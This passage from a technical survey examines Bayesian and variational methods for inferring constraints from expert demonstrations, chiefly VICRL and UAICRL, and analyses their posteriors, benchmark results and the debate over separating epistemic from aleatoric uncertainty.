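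A smaller experiment shows how uncertainty about the reward can affect a decision. The agent knows the reward of every square except one, which lies on a shortcut, and the single demonstration is consistent with either using or avoiding the shortcut. An agent that plans with the average reward takes the shortcut, while one that subtracts two standard deviations from that average goes around. This choice depends strongly on the width of the prior, and with a narrower prior the second agent could also have taken the shortcut.

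On the 100 grids, planning for the worst tenth of possible rewards raised the return in those cases only from 49.0 to 49.7 and reduced the average return from 106.4 to 89.6. On this scale, a random policy earns 0 and the best policy earns 100 under the true reward. The posterior was more useful for choosing where to request the next demonstration. In the spacecraft task, choosing starting points by their uncertainty did substantially better than choosing at random.

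### Where constraints differ from rewards

All the experiments by Bajgar and colleagues infer rewards, and several of QVIRL's steps would need to change to infer constraints. QVIRL learns by following gradual changes in the likelihood. A slightly lower reward on route A makes the courier's trips slightly less probable, but a strict ban on A makes them impossible, so the likelihood drops straight to zero. A finite penalty keeps the likelihood above zero, but the indicator for whether A is banned still jumps between "permitted" and "forbidden", with no gradual change to follow.

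Knowing the nominal reward makes constraint inference easier by setting a scale for the penalties. Bayesian REX has to fix the overall size of its weights, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. In PBICRL, a penalty of 10 is equivalent to a definite amount of time or distance under the known reward.

But the same knowledge makes a Gaussian posterior a poor fit. If a cell's nominal reward is known, the only unknown is whether a penalty applies. If there is a 10% chance of a penalty of 50 and a 90% chance of none, the mean penalty is 5 and the standard deviation is 15. A Gaussian with those values gives a penalty above 40 a probability of only 1%, so an agent that relied on it would underestimate the chance of a severe violation by a factor of ten. It also gives a 37% probability to a negative penalty, which would be a reward for entering the cell.

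## A variational posterior over a neural cost function (VICRL)

BICRL keeps a separate indicator for every state, which is unworkable for a car on a motorway. Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL) replaces the indicators with a neural network that takes any state and action and outputs a probability distribution over their feasibility. Guiliang Liu and four co-authors introduced it in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2023). VICRL keeps the loop of Anwar and colleagues but changes the output of the constraint network.

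### Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem

Variational inference, which QVIRL also uses, adjusts a simple distribution q to bring it as close as possible to the true posterior. As in Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule, the measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), which is never negative. Nobody can compute the divergence from an unknown posterior directly, but an identity gets around this. If φ stands for the feasibilities and D for the demonstrations, then

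log p(D) = { E_q[log p(D | φ)] − KL(q ‖ p(φ)) } + KL(q ‖ p(φ | D)).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that raises the part in braces must lower the last term, the divergence from the posterior, by the same amount. The part in braces is called the evidence lower bound because it cannot exceed log p(D), the log of the evidence. Its first term rewards feasibilities that make the demonstrations probable, and its second penalises q for moving away from the prior. Without the penalty, the best q would put all its probability on the single set of feasibilities that makes the demonstrations most probable.

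### A Beta distribution for each state and action

VICRL describes each feasibility with a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two positive parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α+β), and at a given mean it gets narrower as α+β grows. The network f produces two numbers for each state-action pair, and a standard function makes them positive:

φ(s,a) ~ Beta(α, β), where (α, β) = log(1 + exp(f(s,a))).

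The cost is 1 − φ, as before. The likelihood is the maximum-entropy one, with feasibilities in place of a strict ban. For N demonstrations,

log p(D | φ) = Σᵢ [R(τᵢ) + Σₜ log φ(sₜ,aₜ)] − N log Z(φ),

where Z(φ) adds up exp(R(τ)) over all trajectories, each multiplied by the feasibilities along it. For the penalty, VICRL adds up one divergence per state-action pair in the data. If the prior is Beta(α₀, β₀), each of these is

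log[Γ(α+β)/Γ(α₀+β₀)] + log[Γ(α₀)Γ(β₀)/(Γ(α)Γ(β))] + (α−α₀)[ψ(α)−ψ(α+β)] + (β−β₀)[ψ(β)−ψ(α+β)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm.

Each round updates the policy and the network as in the earlier loop, except that the penalty also pulls both parameters towards the prior. This takes about as much computation as the version that returns a single answer. One training run took two to four hours on the robot tasks and ten to twelve on the highway tasks.

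VICRL gains some of its speed by training one policy and using it for every sampled set of feasibilities. Strictly, each set has its own Z and its own best policy, as each constraint set did in BICRL. Bajgar and colleagues criticise a similar shortcut in the 2021 variational method for rewards, which ties its posterior to a single estimate of Q* and so to a single policy. They argue that this makes the posterior much too narrow.

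### Two priors with the same mean

The benchmark paper's appendix lists batch sizes, layer sizes and random seeds but not α₀ or β₀, and refers readers to the code for the rest. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* re-tested VICRL in 2026 with configurations from the original paper and code, and lists (9, 1) and (0.9, 0.1) as settings for (α₀, β₀). Both give a mean feasibility of 0.9, or an expected cost of 0.1, so they look similar to the prior inclusion probability of 0.1 in the courier example.

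Beta(9, 1), however, has a single hump near 1 and gives only a 0.2% probability that feasibility is below 0.5. Beta(0.9, 0.1) piles up at both ends of the range and puts that probability at about 8%, which is much closer to the belief that a road is either open or closed.

If we leave out the detour and let the courier's feasibility φ for the shortcut B multiply its weight, as in VICRL's likelihood, the three trips on A have likelihood 1/(1 + 2φ)³. Exact updating then raises the expected cost of B from 0.10 to 0.12 under Beta(9, 1) and to 0.39 under Beta(0.9, 0.1). With an open-or-closed label and the same prior mean, the expected cost was about 0.75. Three trips change the estimate little under Beta(9, 1) because that prior gives almost no probability to a closed road.

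An engineer who knew only that the prior cost is 10% could therefore misjudge the updated cost of an obvious shortcut by a factor of about three. Exact updating would leave the cost of the yard, E, at 0.10 under either prior, but VICRL might not.

### Does the policy obey every sample or the average?

The benchmark paper attributes VICRL's cautious behaviour to a policy that must satisfy all the sampled constraints. But the paper's optimisation problem sets a weaker requirement, limiting only the expected cost, averaged over the policy's trajectories and the random costs. A figure caption in the appendix names two variants, "VICRL-RS" and "VICRL-VaR". The second presumably uses value at risk, the cost at a chosen bad percentile, so the researchers may have tried more than one rule.

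The choice determines whether the posterior's width affects safety. For a state-action pair with a mean feasibility of 0.5, Beta(2, 2) has a standard deviation of 0.22 and Beta(20, 20) has one of 0.08, but the expected cost is 0.5 in both cases. If VICRL draws the feasibilities of different pairs independently, the expected feasibility of a trajectory that visits each pair once is the product of the means, which doesn't depend on the width either.

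A wider posterior can even make a risky route look better. If a trajectory crosses the same pair twice and one draw applies to both visits, its expected feasibility is 0.30 under Beta(2, 2) and 0.26 under Beta(20, 20), so the agent slightly prefers the pair it knows less about.

A policy that had to satisfy every sample would behave in the opposite way and mostly avoid the uncertain pair. With ten draws, the chance that at least one falls below 0.2 is 67% for Beta(2, 2) and about 1 in 7,500 for Beta(20, 20). Anyone who relies on VICRL for safety should check which rule their code applies, since under the expected-cost rule the agent would ignore most of what the posterior adds to a point estimate.

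### The benchmark

Each robot task has a simple hidden rule about position. Half-Cheetah and Ant have the same limit as in the 2021 experiments, three units behind the origin, and Walker has that limit too. Swimmer must stay behind a line half a unit in front of the origin. In the Pendulum task, a cart balances a pole, and the reward is ten times as high on the left as on the right, but going too far left breaks the rule. The two highway tasks replay recorded German traffic around a simulated car, with a rule about the car's speed in one and its distance from other cars in the second. The network receives up to 78 measurements, with no indication of which ones matter.

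The researchers trained experts with knowledge of the true rule and discarded any expert trajectory that broke it. They also chose highway limits that an agent could meet if it knew the rule. A speed limit of 35 metres per second would have been unworkable because many of the recorded cars started out faster than that. With a required gap of 40 or 60 metres, even an agent that knew the rule often drove off the road to keep its distance.

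VICRL had three rivals. The first was the maximum-entropy loop of Anwar and colleagues. The adversarial method trains a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's and adds the log of its output to the reward, and the classifier method uses a similar network as a cost. The table gives constraint violation rates over 100 test runs, in per cent (the appendix says 50 runs):

| Task | VICRL | Maximum entropy | Adversarial | Classifier |
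|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0 | 40 | 0 | 47 |
| Ant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 39 | 73 | 100 | 58 |
| Walker | 7 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Swimmer | 59 | 88 | 42 | 84 |
| Highway, speed | 24 | 31 | 14 | 33 |
| Highway, distance | 31 | 41 | 19 | 33 |

VICRL had a lower violation rate than the maximum-entropy loop in six of the seven tasks. It also usually earned more reward before any violation, for example 13,670 against 8,546 on Ant. On Swimmer, the adversarial method earned three times as much reward as VICRL. Its low violation rates on the highway are less impressive, because its car kept leaving the road.

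According to the researchers' significance tests, the differences between VICRL and the maximum-entropy loop on Ant and Walker could be due to chance. The researchers compared repeated runs of already trained models, then averaged the results over the random seeds. This shows whether those particular models differ, but with five seeds for the robots and three for the highway, the tests are much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone trained both methods again.

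None of this isolates the benefit of a posterior. VICRL uses a different regulariser from the maximum-entropy loop and adds random noise to the feasibilities during training. Either difference could make a policy more cautious, whether or not the widths of the Beta distributions reflect real uncertainty. The benchmark measured violations and reward but not calibration.

A smaller experiment on 7-by-7 grids compared the learned constraints directly with the true ones. Most methods, including VICRL, produced policies that matched the expert well, but the constraints they recovered differed significantly from the true ones and were usually too large. The researchers concluded that the penalty on large constraint sets had only a limited effect.

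### Later tests

The 2026 re-test gave each method 40 trajectories that people recorded by steering simulated robots with a keyboard. VICRL had the lowest average cost of any method in three of the four tasks. In the first, which has a simple boundary, its cost was 5.5, compared with 392 for an agent trained without a constraint. It also earned slightly more reward there than the human demonstrators.

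VICRL did badly on the other tasks. Its reward was −14.1 on a task where a car must press buttons, against 14.1 for the people, and −9.1 on one where the car pushes an object, against 7.5. Its costs on these two tasks were low because the agents failed to do them. On the fourth task, a course with several obstacles, VICRL's cost of 63 was no better than the 57 to 61 of an unconstrained agent trained with the same kind of algorithm.

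This pattern suggests that VICRL works adequately when the constraint is a single straight boundary, as in most of its original tasks, but poorly when the forbidden regions are scattered. The exact rankings are uncertain because the experiments used only three random seeds and the results varied widely (the cost in the pushing task was 55.8 with a standard deviation of 71.5).

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes earlier methods' weak results on several benchmark tasks to their nested optimisation. Its simpler method, which isn't designed to produce a posterior, matched or outperformed earlier work on a collection of continuous-control tasks. So the 2023 scores are no longer a good guide to the state of the art, and a low violation rate doesn't require a posterior.

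### What the width of the Beta measures

The training objective gives the width of the Beta a different meaning from the one we would like, which is how much uncertainty the demonstrations leave about the question.

The demonstrations enter through the expected value of log φ, which for a Beta distribution is ψ(α) − ψ(α+β). This is −0.833 for Beta(2, 2) and −0.706 for Beta(20, 20). Both have the same mean, but the narrower distribution gives a higher value because a draw below the mean lowers log φ more than a draw equally far above it raises it. A Half-Cheetah run has 1,000 steps, so narrowing the Beta this much at every step would add about 128 to this term without changing the mean feasibility.

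On the policy's own trajectories the sign is reversed. A lower log φ improves the objective there, and so does a wider Beta at a given mean. For the courier, the two terms would narrow the Beta on route A and widen it on the shortcut B, although the trips are most informative about B. Once the policy behaves like the demonstrator, the two terms cancel, leaving only the pull towards the prior.

That pull is also too strong. VICRL adds one penalty for every pair in the data, so it counts the prior again each time the same pair appears. Suppose the demonstrator takes one action 100 times, the prior is Beta(9, 1), and we ignore the policy term and treat each occurrence as evidence that the action is permitted. Counting the prior once gives Beta(109, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.009. Counting it 100 times gives Beta(10, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.083, and the result would be the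 same after one visit or a million. The prior itself has a standard deviation of 0.090, so the posterior's width would hardly distinguish an action the expert took many times from one that nobody has tried.

The problem is more basic for undemonstrated states, because the sum covers only pairs in the data. The benchmark paper writes D in this formula instead of its usual symbol for the demonstrations, so the sum may also include the policy's trajectories. Either way, a state that neither the expert nor the policy visits contributes nothing to the objective, so the objective doesn't pull the posterior towards the prior there, and α and β are whatever the network extrapolates.

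VICRL's uncertainty need not grow with distance from the data. Suppose the network's two outputs are 4 and 1 at the edge of the data, which gives a mean feasibility of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.16. If the outputs rise to 12 and 3 further out, the mean stays at 0.80 but the standard deviation falls to 0.10. VICRL's posterior would then be narrower where it has no data. With other starting weights, the outputs might fall instead. In the courier example, the yard's posterior equalled its prior, which was uninformative but predictable.

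Bajgar and colleagues say plainly that QVIRL has the same limitation, since training shapes its posterior only where there are data. They recommend computing the penalty on auxiliary states too, taken from runs of the current policy or from old recordings by non-experts, because uncertainty is most useful where the expert did not go. The same fix would suit VICRL. An engineer could add randomly chosen states from the whole map, including the yard, and count each of them once. (UAICRL, a later method, instead uses dropout and generated trajectories.)

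### The critique of evidential uncertainty

VICRL's output resembles that of evidential networks, which are classifiers that predict a distribution over class probabilities rather than just the probabilities themselves. The width of this distribution is meant to show how much the network doesn't know. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the usual training cannot produce a width that shows this.

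They start from the premise that the data contain outcomes but no examples of correct uncertainty. A coin's tosses can show that its chance of heads is 0.5, but there is no true width to compare a predicted distribution with. They then consider training a network on an ordinary loss averaged over its predicted distribution. For common losses, including the logarithmic loss, this average is never lower than the loss at the distribution's mean. They prove that the network therefore does best by predicting a single point, however few tosses there are. The same effect favours Beta(20, 20) over Beta(2, 2).

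A penalty for leaving the prior prevents the collapse, but the weight on the penalty then determines how certain the prediction is. In simulations with the same ten tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of the best prediction was 0 (total certainty) with a weight of 0.00001, 7.4 with a weight of 0.1, and 9.96 with a weight of 10. A uniform prediction, which expresses total ignorance, would have an entropy of 9.97.

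The 2021 variational method for rewards has a comparable setting, which controls how tightly the rewards must agree with the estimated values. Bajgar and colleagues found that a low setting returned the prior and a high one concentrated the posterior near a single point. Even with the setting that brought the posterior closest to the correct one on ten separate grids, the method's intervals were still overconfident.

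Bengs and colleagues themselves discuss a good reply to part of this critique. Bissiri and co-workers showed in 2016 that minimising an average loss plus a divergence from the prior produces a legitimate posterior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the result is ordinary Bayesian updating. The evidence lower bound has this form, so a variational method with the right likelihood, one prior for the whole problem and a flexible enough q is as sound as Bayes' rule. Collapse to a point comes from leaving out the prior, which VICRL includes.

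But the defence holds only if the prior counts once for the whole data set. Bengs and colleagues object to penalties attached to each training example, because such a prior's influence does not fade as the data grow. In their own simulation, uncertainty did shrink with more tosses, at about the rate expected if the penalty had counted once. VICRL's formula attaches the penalty to each example, so their objection applies unless an implementation rescales the penalty.

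The theorems concern labelled outcomes, such as heads or tails, and VICRL has no labels for forbidden and permitted actions. Its policy term also pushes in the opposite direction, so the proof that the prediction collapses to a point doesn't apply directly. The argument about the missing ground truth still applies, because recordings of an expert don't contain the correct width for a state the expert never visited, and only a prior can supply it.

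### Ensembles and normalising flows

VICRL also treats state-action pairs as independent once the network has set their parameters. It therefore can't represent the belief that one of two bridges is closed but probably not both. A sample from its posterior is noisy, with one cell permitted and its neighbour forbidden at random, even when the average map is smooth.

An ensemble would preserve such links, because each network in it gives a complete map of the constraints. The usual method is to train several copies of the constraint network from different random starting weights, sometimes on different subsets of the demonstrations, and to treat their disagreement as uncertainty. If half of the copies close the first bridge and the other half close the second, a planner that checks the route against each copy can find that every copy blocks the shortcut.

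However, the share of copies that classify a state as unsafe need not match the posterior probability that it is unsafe, and five copies can express only a few levels of probability. In unvisited states, their disagreement depends on the starting weights and the training procedure, which together act as an unstated prior. If the network is biased towards few constraints, all the copies may classify the yard as safe. This resembles the failure of Bayesian REX in Seaquest, where nearly all the sampled rewards favoured an idle submarine.

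Bajgar and colleagues included an ensemble of a strong single-answer imitation method among their baselines to test whether ensembling alone was enough. QVIRL reached expert-like scores with fewer demonstrations and varied less between runs, but the researchers compared only rewards and performance and did not check probabilities for unvisited states.

A normalising flow starts with a simple random variable z, usually Gaussian, and passes it through a chain of invertible functions to obtain x. Because each step can be undone, the density of the result is easy to calculate:

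log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det(∂x/∂z)|,

where the last term accounts for how much the functions stretch or squeeze the space around z. With enough steps, the result can be skewed, have several peaks and link many variables. Applied to the weights of a cost network, a flow could in principle give both bridge explanations their correct shares. QVIRL's paper mentions a modest relative of this idea, which warps its Gaussian with a fixed type of curve to allow for skew and heavy tails.

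Even a small network has thousands of weights, and a flow over all of them takes a lot of compute to train. It would also need a prior on the weights, and it is hard to work out what that prior implies for any particular yard. A flow for a single feasibility would take little compute to train, but it would add little, since a Beta with small parameters can already have peaks at both 0 and 1.

Neither approach seems to be widely used for constraints. The table of main algorithms in Liu and colleagues' survey has 18 entries, and none lists "ensemble" or "normalising flow" as its framework. The labels are broad, so some methods may still use ensembles or flows internally. VICRL is the only entry under variational inference.

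## Separating ignorance from randomness with UAICRL

An agent can break a rule because it never learned the rule, or because random dynamics made it slip despite knowing the rule. VICRL's posterior concerns only the first cause. *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) aims to handle both. Its method, UAICRL, keeps the loop of Anwar and colleagues but changes the policy step to handle aleatoric uncertainty and the constraint step to handle epistemic uncertainty. Xu and Liu use "aleatoric uncertainty" to mean random dynamics, such as ice on a bend. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the network has to evaluate trajectories unlike any it was trained on.

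### Limiting the cost of the worst runs

Earlier methods limit the average cost over many runs. Suppose two roads both have an average cost of 0.1. On the first, every run costs 0.1. On the second, one run in ten slides on an icy bend into a forbidden square and costs 1, and the rest cost nothing. Any limit on the average allows both roads or neither.

UAICRL instead limits the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst runs. At a risk level of 0.25, these are the worst quarter of all runs. The first road still scores 0.1, but the second scores 0.4, because its bad runs make up two fifths of the worst quarter. With a limit of 0.2, the agent could take only the first road.

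Computing the CVaR requires the whole distribution of future cost. UAICRL's cost estimator describes this distribution with 64 quantiles, the values that divide it into equally probable parts, and learns them from the relation

Z(s) = C(s,A) + γZ(S′).

Here Z(s) is the total discounted cost from state s onwards, C(s,A) is the cost of the next action, and S′ is the state that follows. All three are random, and the two sides of the equation have the same distribution. An ordinary cost estimate applies the same relation only to averages.

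The experiments used a cost limit of 0.00000001, which is so small that limiting the CVaR permits nearly the same policies as limiting the average cost. Costs are never negative, so the worst quarter of runs can cost, on average, at most four times the overall average. Any policy with an average cost below a quarter of the limit therefore also meets the CVaR limit. The benefit must come mainly from training, where the CVaR pushes the policy harder away from places where it might slip.

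The distribution also describes only the learned cost. If the constraint network wrongly classifies a school playground as permitted, driving across it adds no cost, even in the worst runs.

### Disagreement among dropout samples

UAICRL measures ignorance by using dropout to produce several versions of the constraint network and comparing them. Dropout switches off random units in the network. Engineers mostly use it during training, but if they leave it on afterwards, the same input gives a slightly different output on each pass. UAICRL treats each pass as a sample from an approximate posterior over the network's weights.

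The measure of disagreement is the mutual information between the weights and the label "permitted" or "forbidden". This is the amount we would expect to learn about the weights if someone told us the true label. If M passes give a trajectory the feasibilities φ₁ to φ_M, the estimate is

I ≈ H(average of the φₘ) − average of the H(φₘ),

where H(φ) = −φ log φ − (1−φ) log(1−φ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question. The first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the uncertainty within each pass, so the difference is the part due to disagreement. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes this decomposition as standard for active learning and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

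With two passes and natural logarithms, the measure works out like this:

| Feasibility in the two passes | Total entropy | Average entropy within passes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The average feasibility is 0.5 in every row, so an agent that used only the average could not distinguish these cases. UAICRL's agent cannot distinguish them either, because the method uses the mutual information only to train the constraint network and never passes it to the policy.

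Dropout is a doubtful posterior because nothing makes the spread of its outputs depend on the amount of data. A unit that drops out in 20% of passes does so whether the network has trained on ten demonstrations or a million, although training can change how much each unit matters. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) cite a proof that uncertainty from dropout need not shrink as data accumulate, and they found the same problem in practice. They compared four methods on three simple control tasks, and only an evidential network became more certain during training. When they replaced the agent's observations with pure noise, dropout and ensembles were poor at detecting the change. Their agents predicted rewards, and a constraint network might behave better, but Xu and Liu do not check whether their network's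 uncertainty shrinks with more demonstrations.

### Extra trajectories from a flow network

UAICRL tries to reduce the mutual information by adding trajectories from a flow network to the training data. This network is unrelated to the normalising flows in the discussion of VICRL. It generates trajectories rather than probabilities of constraints, so it is not a posterior over constraints.

Flow is like water running from the start state along every possible trajectory. The amount entering a state must equal the amount leaving it, except at rewarded end states, where some drains away. To generate a trajectory, the algorithm repeatedly chooses an action with probability proportional to the flow through it. In continuous spaces, it approximates the flow through a state using 10,000 randomly chosen actions, and a second network predicts the previous state.

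UAICRL trains two such generators. The expert generator gets a reward of 1 for finishing in a state from the demonstrations, and the other gets the same reward for finishing in a state from the current policy's trajectories. The algorithm labels the expert generator's trajectories as permitted and adds them to the demonstrations. It adds the other generator's trajectories to the policy's, and the update lowers the feasibility of both.

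The constraint network then maximises

(demonstration term − policy term) + weight × average of H(φₘ) on unfamiliar trajectories.

The bracketed part is the loop's usual objective, averaged over dropout passes and computed on the enlarged data. The last part comes from the mutual information.

### Violation rates and ablations

Xu and Liu first tested UAICRL on three 7-by-7 gridworlds in which a random action replaced the agent's choice 1% of the time. The constraint violation rates, in per cent, were:

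| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAICRL | 13 | 9 | 34 |
| VICRL | 35 | 33 | 45 |
| Maximum-entropy loop | 53 | 33 | 63 |
| Classifier | 33 | 19 | 58 |

UAICRL also earned the most reward on the first and third maps, while the classifier earned slightly more on the second.

Random actions explain few of these violations. On a route of ten moves, the chance of at least one random action is under 10%, and many random actions are harmless. Yet UAICRL broke the rule in 34% of runs on the third map, and in 38% when Xu and Liu cut the rate of random actions to 0.1%. Most of the violations must come from errors in the constraint or the policy, so better handling of randomness can explain only part of UAICRL's lead.

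The robot tasks came from the VICRL benchmark, with random noise added to the motion. The table gives averages over four runs, with violation rates in per cent:

| Task | Risk level | Violations, UAICRL | Violations, VICRL | Reward, UAICRL | Reward, VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.25 | 7 | 57 | 1,714 | 615 |
| Pendulum | 0.25 | 52 | 91 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Ant | 0.95 | 42 | 37 | 1,314 | 642 |
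| Walker | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 92 |
| Swimmer | 0.95 | 86 | 88 | 177 | 106 |

UAICRL earned more reward before any violation in all five tasks, but it reduced violations substantially only in the two with a risk level of 0.25. The other three used 0.95. By the paper's definition, that level averages over all but the best 5% of runs, which can exceed the plain average by only about 5%, so the tail constraint was almost the same as a constraint on the average. (Some software counts risk levels from the other end, and then 0.95 would mean the worst 5%.) This pattern suggests that the CVaR accounted for much of the reduction in violations, but five tasks are too few to be sure, especially since no method violated the constraint in Walker.

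VICRL had no constraint violations on Half-Cheetah in its original benchmark, but its violation rate here is 57%. Xu and Liu say they controlled the noise and the number of demonstrations to make the tasks hard for methods that ignore uncertainty.

In the highway test, the car had to stay below 40 metres per second while noise disturbed its controls. UAICRL earned the most reward and kept violations fairly low. The adversarial method broke the limit least often but was too cautious to make much progress. When Xu and Liu added a rule about distance to other cars, rewards fell considerably and the violation rate stayed about the same.

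One experiment tested the policy step alone by giving agents the true constraint. On Half-Cheetah, limiting the CVaR instead of the average usually led to fewer violations, though sometimes the agent became too cautious to earn much reward. In a gridworld, an agent with ordinary training moved left past some forbidden squares, while the agent that learned the cost distribution moved diagonally away from them, leaving a wider gap.

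Two other versions of UAICRL, one without the tail constraint and one without the generated data, both generally beat the older methods. Xu and Liu did not report a version that kept the generated data and dropped only the entropy reward, so the experiments do not show whether the mutual-information term helps.

### Less disagreement without more knowledge

There is reason to doubt that it does. Reducing the mutual information means lowering its first term or raising its second. Xu and Liu treat the first term as independent of the network's weights and rely on the generated data to lower it. Their objective therefore keeps only the second term, which rewards high entropy within each dropout pass. But in practice they estimate both terms from the same passes, so both depend on the network.

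Suppose two passes give the courier's yard, E, feasibilities of 0.05 and 0.95. The entropy reward pulls both towards 0.5. The mutual information falls from 0.49 to 0.19 when they reach 0.2 and 0.8, and to zero when they reach 0.5, even though nobody has visited the yard or learned anything about it.

The entropy reward may still make the agent safer. An expected cost of 0.5 is high enough to keep an agent with a tiny cost limit out of the yard. The effect resembles that of a prior inclusion probability of 0.5 for unfamiliar places, and the weight on the entropy reward determines how strong it is.

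The strength of the warning also depends on whether the code applies the entropy reward to single steps or whole trajectories. A trajectory's feasibility is the product of the feasibilities of its steps, so the entropy of a 1,000-step trajectory is highest when each step has a feasibility of 0.9993. The cost per step is then 0.0007, compared with 0.5 if the reward applies to single steps. Dividing the shortcut into smaller cells caused a similar problem for the prior.

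Xu and Liu answer that the generated trajectories cover what the demonstrations miss. Once the data include a trajectory and its label, the network has nothing left to learn about that trajectory. They show a gridworld where the maximum-entropy loop wrongly forbade several squares, and where a generated path absent from the demonstrations helped UAICRL avoid this mistake. They also report that the generated data helped more in Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker than in Swimmer and Pendulum. The last two have fewer state variables, so the same number of demonstrations covers more of the possible states and leaves less for the generator to add.

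This answer works only if the generated trajectories are labeled correctly, which the algorithm doesn't guarantee. The algorithm executes each chosen action to find the next state, so a generated trajectory is at least physically possible. But its label depends only on which generator produced it, and the expert generator's reward depends only on where the trajectory ends.

Routes A and B both end at the customer, so the expert generator earns the same reward for producing either. Because it trains on recorded trips, the generator will tend to produce routes that resemble A, but it could also produce B and so label the closed shortcut as permitted. If a tenth of the enlarged set of demonstrations used B, the constraint update would keep favouring B until a tenth of the policy's trajectories used it too.

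The generator also has no information about the rules beyond the demonstrations and its assumptions. It can fill gaps between demonstrations, which seems to be why it helped in the gridworld. It adds little information about the yard, since no recorded trip finished there and neither generator earns a reward for visiting it. SafeQIL, from *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, avoids the labelling problem by not generating labelled trajectories.

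### Two meanings of randomness

The two steps of UAICRL address separate quantities, not two parts of one total. In the policy step, "aleatoric" refers to random dynamics. Researchers usually also call the second term of the mutual-information formula, the average entropy within passes, "aleatoric", but that term concerns noise in the label. Ice can make a car slide onto the verge, but it does not change whether the verge is forbidden. With label noise, the verge would be forbidden on some days and permitted on others, in identical circumstances.

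A hard constraint has no such noise. In each sample from an exact posterior, such as the one BICRL approximates, every state is either forbidden or permitted, so the second term is zero and the mutual information equals the total entropy. For the yard, it is 0.69 with a prior inclusion probability of 0.5 and 0.33 with a prior of 0.1, so it reflects only the prior.

Neural networks, however, often give feasibilities between 0 and 1. If every dropout pass gives the yard a feasibility of 0.5, the formula attributes all the uncertainty to randomness in the rule, even though it comes from ignorance. For a hard constraint, the total entropy is a better measure of the network's uncertainty than the split. The split makes more sense for a road that closes on random days.

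### Whether the two can be separated at all

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. A learner that considers every feasibility from 0 to 1 equally likely scores 0.19 nats (0.28 bits). A learner that is sure the feasibility is exactly 0 or exactly 1, but doesn't know which, scores the maximum of 0.69 nats. Wimmer and colleagues consider this the wrong way round, since the second learner knows more. The objection is weaker for hard constraints, because the second learner knows only that the rule has no exceptions, and 0.69 seems a fair score for not knowing what the rule allows. But a network that gives intermediate values is closer to the first learner.

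They also point out that the aleatoric estimate depends on what the model has learned. In three of four cases in their image tests, the estimate fell as the training set grew, although the true randomness had not changed.

The number of passes adds a further distortion, which Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Suppose a state has a 3% chance of being forbidden under a hard constraint. If each of ten passes outputs 0 or 1, their average can represent a chance of 0% or 10%, but not 3%. To represent 3%, nine passes could output a feasibility of 1 and the tenth 0.7. The total entropy is then 0.135, and the formula attributes 45% of it to randomness. Christensen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, no other ten outputs with the same average would reduce that share. Small probabilities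 like this one matter most to an agent deciding whether a route is safe enough.

More passes reduce the problem, but larger networks seem to make it worse. In their image tests, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a large network behaves like many small ones whose differing predictions average out internally.

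Other image classifiers give similar results. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked images in much the same order for all twelve methods it tested on ImageNet. *Position* (2026), a paper about how to represent uncertainty, lists several studies in which the aleatoric estimate was better than the epistemic one at detecting unfamiliar inputs, the opposite of what the names suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes mutual information as an estimate, sometimes a very inaccurate one, of how much uncertainty further data would remove. It criticises several papers, including the two that Xu and Liu cite for their measure, for confusing a model's predictions with the process that generates the data.

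Sale and co-workers, quoted in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), still defend the distinction and blame the failures on particular mathematical frameworks. The courier example supports this view, since whether the yard is closed and whether the van skids are plainly different questions. An imperfect split can also be useful. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that mutual information has worked well in active learning. Charpentier and colleagues found that agents learned faster, and coped better with altered environments, when they chose actions by sampling from their epistemic uncertainty instead of their aleatoric uncertainty. But deciding whether to cross the yard requires an accurate probability, not just the rough ranking that is enough for choosing what to explore.

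*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) contains the result that best fits the yard. Young considers a learner whose data all come from one region, while the answer in a second region is fixed but unknown. The mutual information for the second region stays at its maximum of 0.69 however much data the learner gets from the first, but a single observation in the second region reduces it to zero. Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data would remove, like ours about the shortcut, from ignorance that only data from elsewhere can remove, like ours about the yard.

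Young also trained ensembles of eight networks on a slightly noisy version of this problem. The correct mutual information was 0.368 throughout, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. All eight networks had learned the best available prediction, 50%, so they no longer disagreed.

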